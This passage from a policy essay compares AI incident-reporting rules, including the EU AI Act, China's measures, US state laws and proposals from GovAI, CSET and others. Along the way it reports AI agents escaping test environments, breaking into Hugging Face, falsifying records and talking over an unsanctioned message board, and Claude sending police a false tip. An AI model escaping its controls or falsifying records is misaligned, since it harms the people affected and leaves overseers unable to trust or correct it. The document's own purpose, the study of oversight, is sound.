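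Some high-risk systems have a lighter duty, because other EU laws already require similar reports. Medical devices are the main example. Article 73 requires their makers to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

It is unclear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Union's *Article 113* as amended, those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

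Article 73 formally applies already because it is outside the postponed chapter. But that chapter contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the most natural reading is that nobody has to report under Article 73 until December 2027. A regulator could argue that the duty already covers systems that will later count as high-risk, and a cautious company might report on that basis.

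Article 55 is clearly in force. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Member states set the penalties for breaches of Article 73. The Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets in the information they receive.

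Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets deadlines for a first report from companies that sign it: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

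### How far the Commission's guidance binds

Article 73 required the European Commission to publish guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) appeared on 26 September, almost eight weeks late. The draft guidance explains what makes an incident serious and how the duty fits with other EU reporting laws. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not seem to have published one.

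For general-purpose models, the important question is whether a cybersecurity breach counts as a serious incident if nobody is hurt. The Act's list of harms does not mention such breaches. Fischer and Presta report that the Commission has said serious incidents include them, but that this guidance is not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the Act means. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55.

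The guidance for general-purpose models carries more weight than its legal status suggests, because the Commission both wrote it and enforces Article 55. A company that disagrees with the guidance can wait for a fine and challenge it in court, but most would probably prefer to file a report. The law is still uncertain, however. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, while Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report it but that future incidents may escape the duty.

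### China's faster and broader rule

By contrast, China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to network operators in every industry and cover incidents based on the damage to networks, data and services, whatever the cause. They would cover an AI agent shutting down a hospital's network, but not a chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice, because the network would still work.

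The Measures sort incidents into four grades and require reports of the top three. An incident reaches the lowest of those three if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). California's threshold for property damage is more than a thousand times higher.

Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power and banking networks, have one hour to report an incident to the police and the department that oversees their sector. Most other companies have four hours to report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. An operator that cannot yet explain what happened may send the basic facts and add the rest later.

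Such deadlines make sense for an outage, which an operator usually notices at once and which other organisations may be able to contain if they hear of it quickly. They make less sense for an AI developer that finds a suspicious entry in a three-month-old log, because it may need days to work out whether anything happened. China's design does show that a government can set a severity threshold and still cover a wide range of companies, whereas the American states chose to limit both the incidents and the companies covered.

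### What starts each clock

The length of a deadline matters less than it seems to, because the laws start counting at different moments.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days | Discovery of the critical safety incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
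| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| EU, Article 73 | Formally applies; probably no effect before December 2027 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Awareness of the incident, but the report is due at once when a causal link is reasonably likely |
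| EU, Article 55 with the Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Awareness that the model was involved |
| China, cybersecurity measures | In force | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Discovery of the incident |

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act also require an incident that poses imminent danger to be reported within 24 hours of its discovery.

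Suppose an engineer finds logs on a Monday that show an agent escaped its controls and disabled a clinic's equipment, injuring a patient. The company's lawyers conclude on Friday that this was a critical safety incident. If the logs alone were enough for a reasonable belief that one had occurred, the report is due in Illinois on Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it did not discover a "critical safety incident" until Friday, which would make the report due 19 days after the engineer found the logs.

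New York's law includes both moments but does not specify which one starts the deadline. Presumably the earlier one does, because otherwise a company could extend the deadline by delaying its decision.

Unlike the American laws, Article 73 counts its 15 days from the moment the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital learns that a high-risk system it uses has harmed a patient, the maker's 15 days may start before the maker has heard anything. Makers therefore have a reason to require prompt notification in their contracts with customers.

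None of these deadlines runs from the event itself, so a developer that rarely checks its records can still meet them all. SB 53 addresses this only indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish a framework that includes how they identify critical safety incidents. The state can fine developers that do not follow their frameworks, but each developer writes its own and so decides how hard to look for incidents.

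## The case for a wide duty with independent investigation

Supporters of a wider duty think governments will learn of dangerous failures too late if companies must report only deaths, injuries and other serious harm. They want developers to report near misses as well, including those in training, testing and internal use, and outsiders to investigate the serious ones. One of the broadest proposals is *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI policy research group.

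### Harm depends partly on luck

Whether a failure hurts anyone depends partly on things the developer does not control. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police went to a spam folder. If a detective had read it and arrested the wrong person, the model's mistake and the gap in its instructions would have been the same. Engineers could learn as much about preventing false tips from the harmless case as from the harmful one, but a law with a harm threshold requires reporting only the harmful one.

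Suppose that a flaw causes harm once in every 100 times it appears. On average, 99 harmless occurrences will come before the first harmful one, and companies would not have to report any of them if the duty covered only incidents that caused harm. If near misses also had to be reported, the regulator would get about ten warnings before anyone was hurt, even if the company noticed only one occurrence in ten. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any flaw that rarely causes harm.

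Gleb Tsipursky argues in *Independent Australia* that governments usually learn of problems with automated systems from a scandal, an investigation or a court case, by which time people may have lost benefits, jobs or money. Reports can also be used to find new kinds of risk, check whether safety measures work, and help insurers estimate risks, according to Wei and Heim. Near misses are especially useful for checking safety measures because they show which safeguard stopped the harm.

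The argument from luck assumes that harmless failures have the same causes as harmful ones, which is not always true. A thousand reports of agents filling in the wrong web form may reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But the Hugging Face intrusion had clear precursors, including the monitoring alarm of 27 June. If the law had covered near misses and set New York's 72-hour deadline, a regulator could have heard about the alarm by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. Still, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, so they might not have recognised the alarm as a near miss.

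### Which events developers would report

In the first of its seven recommendations, GovAI asks legislators to extend mandatory reporting to near misses, because existing laws can miss even well-known failures. For example, California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

Under this recommendation, a developer would have to report an agent that escaped its test environment even if staff stopped it before it reached anyone else. Legislators would have to define "near miss" carefully, specifying which harm an event must have come close to causing. Hugging Face lost credentials and internal data, so it would probably not call the intrusion a near miss. The intrusion was one only in comparison with the deaths and injuries in California's law.

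The second recommendation is to include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, where all six of the 2026 cases arose. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that one of the two models behind the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased, and concludes that the rules on sharing information need to improve.

A developer would therefore have to monitor its test environments about as closely as its public products. It would also need contracts requiring outside testers to report incidents to it promptly, since Irregular did not notify developers of the May events until late July.

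*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) avoids the problem of defining a near miss. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with verifiable evidence that the model does not threaten national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a certain kind of attacker carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. If a user obtained such help, the developer would have to report it even if the attack never took place.

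Ortega takes this approach from fields where the worst accidents could kill thousands of people: nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. Incident rules in those fields cover near misses or early signs of harm. In March 2025 Ortega accepted that AI systems probably did not yet pose threats on that scale, but expected them to do so soon if recent trends continued.

This definition is attractive because it depends on whether the evidence for a model's safety still holds. But the developer writes the safety case, so a developer that makes only a few vague claims will have few incidents to report unless the government rejects weak cases. The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, which would exclude the unreleased model in the Hugging Face intrusion. Ortega says developers could in principle write the cases earlier, to cover internal use as well.

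### Who would investigate

GovAI's third recommendation is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI invited them, and only within the scope it agreed to. Under a mandatory system, the developer would have to give investigators it had not chosen access to its records and staff.

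Those investigators would need to examine the company as well as its agents. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. OpenAI had given each agent considerable freedom to choose how to do its task, which Singh and Samir Passi call "delegated discretion". An investigator who studied only the agents' messages could explain how they used that freedom, but not why OpenAI gave them so much.

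CSET proposes a permanent, independent board to investigate significant AI incidents. The board would be part of a "hybrid" system in which companies must report certain incidents and can report others voluntarily, and members of the public can file their own reports. CSET designed its standard reporting fields for the compulsory reports, drawing on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. The fields cover more than the American state forms do. A field for the type of incident would have been useful in the Medicare case, because in its first email OpenAI presented a break-in by its own agent as a "security vulnerability".

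Ortega would have a government agency investigate incidents. Developers would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident so that it could coordinate an emergency response if necessary. The agency could then test the model extensively, see some of its internal workings, and read the relevant documents. It could also require all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to change their security and safety procedures.

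These powers would combine two jobs that the United States separates in aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. A single agency could act on its findings faster, but it would sometimes have to investigate whether its own rules had contributed to an incident. That is a good reason to prefer CSET's independent board.

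### Tracing actions and keeping records

An investigator has to establish which agent took an action and who was running it. GovAI's fourth recommendation is to require more reliable attribution. Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police could tell on their own whose agent they were dealing with.

Inside the company, a developer could give every agent its own identifier and login, and record each action under that identifier. If the roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face had shared one account, investigators would have struggled to work out which agent did what, or which test each belonged to.

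Tracing an agent to its operator is harder for outsiders. A developer could send its agents' traffic from published network addresses or attach a digital signature to each request, so that a website's owner could look up the operator. This would have worked for the visa applications, where the model used an ordinary public form. It would work less well for agents that escape through someone else's service, as some did through the web security service urlquery.net, because the website's owner would see only the service's address. In those cases, the developer's internal records matter more.

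The fifth recommendation is to specify what data developers must preserve. In its investigation of OpenAI, METR found that some records were missing and that agents had falsified others. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act restricts changes to a system after a serious incident, but that does not help investigators if nobody recorded what the system did beforehand.

The SAFE proposal, a reporting framework for AI agents, illustrates what evidence a law might list. According to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, more than 120 organisations support the proposal, which names nine categories of evidence, including the agent's instructions, a step-by-step record of its actions, the tools it used, its identity and permissions, and any approvals that people gave. TinyFish warns that such a list also determines which incidents an institution can see, because an event that leaves none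 of the listed evidence may go unnoticed.

A developer would have to store these records where its agents could not alter them, and keep them for a long time. Anthropic found the evidence of its model's first visa application about four months after the event, and would have lost that evidence if it had deleted its logs after 90 days. Long storage is easier to justify for internal tests than for public products, whose records contain users' private conversations.

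### Protection for reports, and repairs afterwards

GovAI's sixth recommendation is to pilot safe harbours, which encourage early and candid reports by limiting the penalties or liability of those who make them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* similarly suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. To qualify, a developer would presumably have to report before anyone else exposed the problem and leave nothing important out.

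Finally, GovAI wants developers to plan how they will fix a failure, regulators to check that they carry out the plan, and the whole industry to learn from it. Sharing lessons across the industry matters because developers can face the same problems, as in the tests at Irregular, where the same security issues affected models from both Anthropic and Google. GovAI notes that EU law does not require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another.

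### What Australia has accepted

In Australia, the PM&C review that followed the Medicare break-in applies the argument from luck to a real case. It finds that the incident's immediate effects mattered less than what it revealed about the country's preparedness, and that more such incidents are to be expected. According to the review, developers know the most about how their models behave, so the government depends on them for prompt and detailed information and "should demand major improvements" in their reporting.

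Two of its 18 recommendations concern reporting. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover, among other things, misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that agents cause. This wording sets no harm threshold. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses. Its example, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is protections "analogous to existing Limited Use protections".

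Australia's Cyber Security Act (Australian Government, 2024) already has rules of this kind. Officials may use a company's report of a ransomware payment only for permitted purposes, and the Act limits the report's use as evidence against that company.

On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations and said it had begun to carry them out. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that they "include mandatory AI company reporting". This goes further than recommendation 3, which is only to consider such reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. But Albanese also said that a bill the government plans to introduce in 2027 would include mandatory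 protections and a regulator to enforce them, so some kind of reporting law seems likely.

The government has not settled which events companies would report, how quickly, or what legal protection they would receive. It is also unclear whether companies would have to report near misses, since the review names them only in the recommendation about supporting reports. Bot Mutiny, relaying *The Guardian*, lists rapid notification and independent evaluation of models among six obligations under consideration. The list does not mention independent investigation of incidents, which is a different task from evaluating a model.

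In October, a parliamentary committee had gone further and called for the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The closest idea in the PM&C review is to explore secondments and staff exchanges with those companies, which would build officials' knowledge but not make them inspectors.

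PM&C published only the recommendations on 10 November. The full report came out later, by early December at the latest.

### Cost, secrecy and the temptation not to look

A wide duty would be expensive. The METR and Redwood investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models and covered mainly one week of events. A full investigation could easily cost several times as much. But California treats a frontier developer as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million, and $400,000 is less than 0.1% of that. Supporters would also limit the burden. Ortega's proposal applies only to frontier developers, and GovAI would reserve investigations for sufficiently serious events. The cost of sorting through near-miss reports is harder to predict, because nobody knows how many there would be.

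Reports could also leak. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its test environment could help an attacker or a competitor, and GovAI wants lessons to reach the whole industry. Confidential reporting reduces this risk, and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading developers, supports timely notice to "the right sets of actors". The METR investigation also suggests that outsiders can publish useful findings even when the company may remove non-public information first. Singh reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. Either company would therefore find it difficult to argue that official investigators are too great a risk, although a central store of incident reports would still attract spies.

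The most serious problem is that a wide duty could discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its own records, and Anthropic found its incidents at Irregular the same way. If the companies had been required to report every near miss they found, and perhaps face an investigation, their lawyers might have advised a smaller search. Reuters notes that both companies told Australia's parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, but that is a much smaller commitment than reporting every near miss.

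Safe harbours are the main answer to this problem, because they mean a company has less to lose by reporting honestly. Preserving data also helps, since a company that ignores its logs risks an investigator reading them later. For voluntary schemes, IAPS suggests that developers pay a sum in advance and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. All three measures would work better if someone checked how hard each company was looking for incidents. The law could require developers to search their records at fixed intervals, but none of GovAI's seven recommendations expressly calls for this.

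## The case for voluntary reporting with legal protection

GovAI treats safe harbours as one part of a compulsory system. Other proposals centre on legal protection and leave most reporting voluntary. Their supporters think governments lack frank information from companies more than anything else. A law can force a company to file a report, but the company still decides how much to explain, and it will explain less if it expects punishment for what it writes.

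### How a frank report can hurt the company that files it

Suppose OpenAI had sent an agency a full account of the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The account would have said that staff had seen agents reach the internet in late May, and that the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. Other developers could have used those details to check their own tests. After the break-in, a lawyer for Hugging Face could have used them as evidence in a negligence suit against OpenAI. A plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which is much easier with a document showing that the defendant knew of the danger.

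OpenAI's lawyers would therefore have had a reason to shorten the account to something like "a test environment allowed unintended network access, and staff corrected it". That might well satisfy the American state laws, whose forms require only a short description. A fine for failing to report would not prevent this, because the company would have filed a report and the agency would not know what the lawyers had removed.

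The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that the value of companies sharing information with each other and with governments "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Uncertainty about what the law lets them share makes this worse.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says reporting could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, replies that a well-designed system would reduce that risk, because a company that reported incidents and learned from them could prove it had acted reasonably. Both could be right, depending on what the company does after reporting. A report of the June alarm would have helped OpenAI in court if the company had then fixed the problem, but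 OpenAI simply resumed the tests on 7 July, so a report would have hurt its case.

Fear of liability also does not explain every missing or late report in 2026, at least by the companies' own accounts. Google said it did not disclose the Gemini incident because the model had made an innocent mistake. OpenAI did tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, but late and at the wrong address. Legal protection would not make a company report an event it considers unimportant, or help it send its report to the right address. Anthropic published accounts of several embarrassing incidents without any special protection.

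### Four kinds of protection

"Legal protection" can mean several things, and each keeps the report away from different people.

| Protection | Whom it restrains | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Agency staff, who may not reveal the report or the reporter's name | Courts or other agencies may still obtain the report unless the law forbids it | NASA's scheme for pilots |
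| Exemption from public records requests | Journalists, competitors and anyone else who could request the file | The agency can still act on the report | California's SB 53 |
| Limits on use in court | Regulators, and sometimes private plaintiffs | They can still prove the same facts with other evidence | Australia's rules on ransomware reports |
| Reduced penalties | The regulator that offers the reduction | Other regulators and private plaintiffs can still act | The White House task force's November 2026 proposal |

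A law can both require reports and protect them, as California's SB 53 does by exempting the required reports from the state's public records law. But that exemption would not have reassured OpenAI's lawyers much in the June example, because the state's Attorney General could still have read the report and sued, and Hugging Face could still have asked a court for it.

A limit on using the reports in court would reassure them more. Such limits usually cover the report but not the underlying facts, so Hugging Face could still have demanded the alarm logs and questioned the on-call staff. It would only have lost the use of the company's written analysis of what went wrong. That seems a reasonable trade, because the company might never have written the analysis without the protection.

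Reduced penalties are the most generous protection and the hardest to justify, because they can excuse the failure itself.

### A reporting hub at NIST

The Federation of American Scientists and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a voluntary national reporting hub in June 2024. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) called for Congress to create the hub, probably at NIST. NIST sets standards but does not punish companies, and it already analyses publicly listed software flaws for its National Vulnerability Database. The proposal compares the arrangement to NASA's reporting scheme for pilots.

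Companies, researchers and members of the public could all file reports. The hub would use the OECD's definitions of both "incident" and "hazard", so it would accept reports of near misses and dangerous capabilities as well as harm. A voluntary system can have such a wide scope because nobody faces a fine for misjudging what it covers. The form would have room for detailed information but require very little, which would keep reporting easy and let companies withhold sensitive details.

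Croxton and colleagues propose two main incentives for reporting. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and they could get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports. A company that refused to let the hub share even a redacted, anonymous version of its report would lose that access. The proposal would also protect employees from retaliation, because some of the most important reports might come from people whose employers would rather they stayed silent.

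The authors estimate the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. The upper figure is about a third of the $73.9 million the government provided in 2024 for its compulsory cyber incident programme, which also has to write and enforce rules.

The hub offers less legal protection than its promise of confidentiality suggests. Staff could pass reports to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The proposal says that "steps should be taken to minimize retribution" against organisations that volunteered information, but it does not bar either body from using a report. A company that feared an FTC case would want the statute to include such a bar.

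According to Jeanmarie, the United States still had no central database of this kind by December 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation has since proposed a related requirement that developers tell the government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

India has also chosen to start by learning from incidents. Its AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025, recommend a national database of AI incidents, meant to show which harms occur in India and how to prevent them, not to punish the organisations that report them. The guidelines are not binding, so they do not require companies to report.

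### The developers' own agreement

Leading developers already share some safety information with one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement, which they first tried out among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as prompts that defeat their safeguards
- threats to the models, such as attempts to steal or tamper with them
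- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including skill at cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving tests or monitoring. The Forum also designed the arrangement to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but its brief gives no examples. The agreement was in force throughout the agent incidents of 2026. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used it to warn the other companies in May, when its staff saw agents reaching the internet. Governments are not parties to the agreement, although the Forum is exploring ways to share information with them.

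The Forum does not oppose compulsory reporting, but it wants legislators to define reportable incidents precisely, by thresholds or types of harm, and to leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary channels. If the compulsory duty is too broad, it argues, minor reports will make serious ones harder to spot, and companies will be more guarded about what they share voluntarily. It also warns against rules under which sharing information can itself trigger a duty to report.

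Its members would have to comply with any compulsory rules, so they have an obvious interest in keeping those rules narrow, but that does not make the argument wrong. A developer will tell its competitors less about a strange log entry if the conversation starts a 72-hour reporting deadline.

### From threats to incentives in Washington

The US federal government moved from warning companies to offering some of them protection within about five weeks. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a non-binding safety accord with President Donald Trump, who called it "morally binding". Days later the FTC signalled that it might take legal action against AI companies over unsafe products.

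When Anthropic disclosed the visa applications on 9 October, the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but did not specify a penalty. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

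Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force assigned the reporting system to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

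Companies might hesitate to confide in this task force because one of its four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC, an enforcement agency. The hub's designers chose NIST because it does not enforce the law. Michael, who is designing the task force's system, could limit who sees the reports, but the task force has not said whether he will.

### The ten voluntary practices

On 16 October, the day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices, which follow the stages of handling an incident.

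| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
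| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

Much of the detail reads like a response to the summer's incidents. Under the first practice, developers should give agents only the access they need, restrict their internet connections to approved destinations where possible, and confine communication between agents to intended channels. This last measure would rule out a message board like the one OpenAI's agents used. The agencies also advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security mistakes.

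As a second practice, developers should decide in advance what counts as an incident or near miss, score its severity, run drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report problems. The Philadelphia police could have used such a channel only if they had known whose model filled in their form, so the channel would work best alongside the tracing that GovAI recommends.

The practices separate notifying affected parties from notifying the government and from publishing. Without this separation, a confidential reporting system could leave victims uninformed. For example, a government agency might learn that an AI agent had broken into a company's servers and keep this secret to encourage more reports, while the company continued to use passwords that had been stolen. Confidentiality should therefore not excuse a developer from telling the people it has harmed.

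The government's own work on reporting was unfinished. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) presented the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants and still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

### The November proposal and the December memo

The task force met again on 12 November and discussed legal protection for companies. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) relays an anonymous official's account. Task force officials told agencies that their standards for acting against companies after cyber incidents might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing important information. They urged the agencies to cap companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. The article presents this as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents, and as a reversal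 of October's threats.

Other accounts describe different beneficiaries. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) cites an official statement about encouraging "critical infrastructure providers", such as banks and energy companies, to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) summarises the recommendation as at least 12 months of flexibility for companies that report vulnerabilities and incidents voluntarily and in good faith. According to the article, the aim was to limit the liability of companies affected by AI-driven attacks.

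If the protection covers only victims, it is consistent with October's warning, because the government would be lenient with a bank that an agent broke into but strict with the agent's developer. If it also covers developers, they could escape some of the consequences the task force had threatened a month earlier. The proposal was probably aimed mainly at victims, since the official statement is better evidence than one anonymous account.

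A White House memo dated 7 December tells agencies to "immediately review" their policies and encourage voluntary sharing of cybersecurity information, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Agencies have 12 months to do so, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), and the memo also covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Companies must still fix any weaknesses they report.

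The memo concerns cybersecurity, so it only partly fits AI incidents. Hugging Face could clearly have used such protection as the victim of a break-in. It is uncertain whether OpenAI could have used it as the developer of the intruding agents. The false murder tip might not qualify, because Claude filled in a public form and did not break into anything.

An agency can promise not to use its own powers against a company, but it generally cannot stop a private lawsuit without a statute. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers some of this information. It shields companies from some liability when they pass cyber threat information to the government through set procedures. The act is due to expire on 11 December 2026 (정, 2026, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*), so the agencies may have to encourage sharing just as the main statutory protection for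 it disappears.

### What companies may leave out

Critics reply that a voluntary system lets companies choose which failures the government hears about. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that when no law requires companies to announce a breach, only the attackers know about it until customers learn that their data is for sale.

Voluntary reports are also a poor basis for comparing companies. If one developer reports 40 incidents and another reports two, the second may be safer or may be disclosing less. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, says that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible companies for harm caused by the least responsible one. Careful developers therefore have some reason to want a reporting requirement that also applies to their competitors.

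Protection can also shield negligence. If a developer ignores an alarm in June, suffers a break-in in July and earns immunity by filing a frank report in August, it escapes the consequences of ignoring the alarm, and its competitors learn that they can do the same. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), written before the November proposal, law professor Zephyr Teachout argues more broadly that AI companies warn of catastrophe while asking for solutions that free them from existing law, including the rules against collusion.

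Narrow protection answers much of this objection. A law could protect the written report but not the conduct it describes, and deny that protection to companies that report late or leave out important facts. The Forum's agreement also suggests that developers can share a lot of safety information while complying with antitrust law. However, a safe harbour has no effect on companies that never report because they are confident nobody will find out.

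### Compulsory reports for the gravest events

Jeanmarie would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but let them report near misses and operational failures voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum's position is similar. Thierer also favours concentrating on critical incidents, and he doubts that broad disclosure rules produce much useful information.

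The division makes sense. After a death, the authorities need to know what happened whether or not the company wants to tell them, and other evidence will often reveal that something went wrong. A near miss may leave no trace outside the company, so the authorities depend much more on the company's willingness to report it.

The boundary between voluntary and compulsory reporting would cause trouble when a developer does not yet know how serious an event is. Suppose a developer files a protected report about an agent that interfered with a hospital's computers, and learns three days later that a patient died as a result. A regulator could use the protected report to show when the developer first knew of the interference, and argue that the compulsory report is late. Legislators could avoid this by letting the first report count towards the compulsory one and starting the deadline when the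 developer learns of the death.

None of the six agent cases of 2026 killed anyone, disrupted critical infrastructure or involved such weapons materials. Under Jeanmarie's division, reporting all six would have been voluntary, so the government would have heard about them only if the companies had chosen to tell it.

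## The case for reports from the public about every kind of AI system

The proposals so far rely mainly on leading AI developers to report their own failures. Other researchers want a national body to accept reports from anyone about any AI system, because patients, workers, customers and journalists often see the harm first. The pharmacy software, for example, might come from a small company that no frontier AI law covers, in which case the hospital doctor who spots the wrong label would be the only person likely to report it.

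### Harm that frontier laws leave out

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes incidents that volunteers submitted to the AI Incident Database in May and June 2023. An eating disorder charity's chatbot gave harmful diet advice, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market, and US regulators were investigating crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot. California's SB 53 would not have required anyone to report these incidents, because none involved a frontier model causing the kinds of harm the law lists.

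Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create another gap. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) introduce a memo they wrote for the Citizens and Technology Lab in response to New York's RAISE Act. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and adapt its strategy as it spread. The developer of a downloaded model has no logs of such an attack, so they argue in the memo that reports should come from the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy a model.

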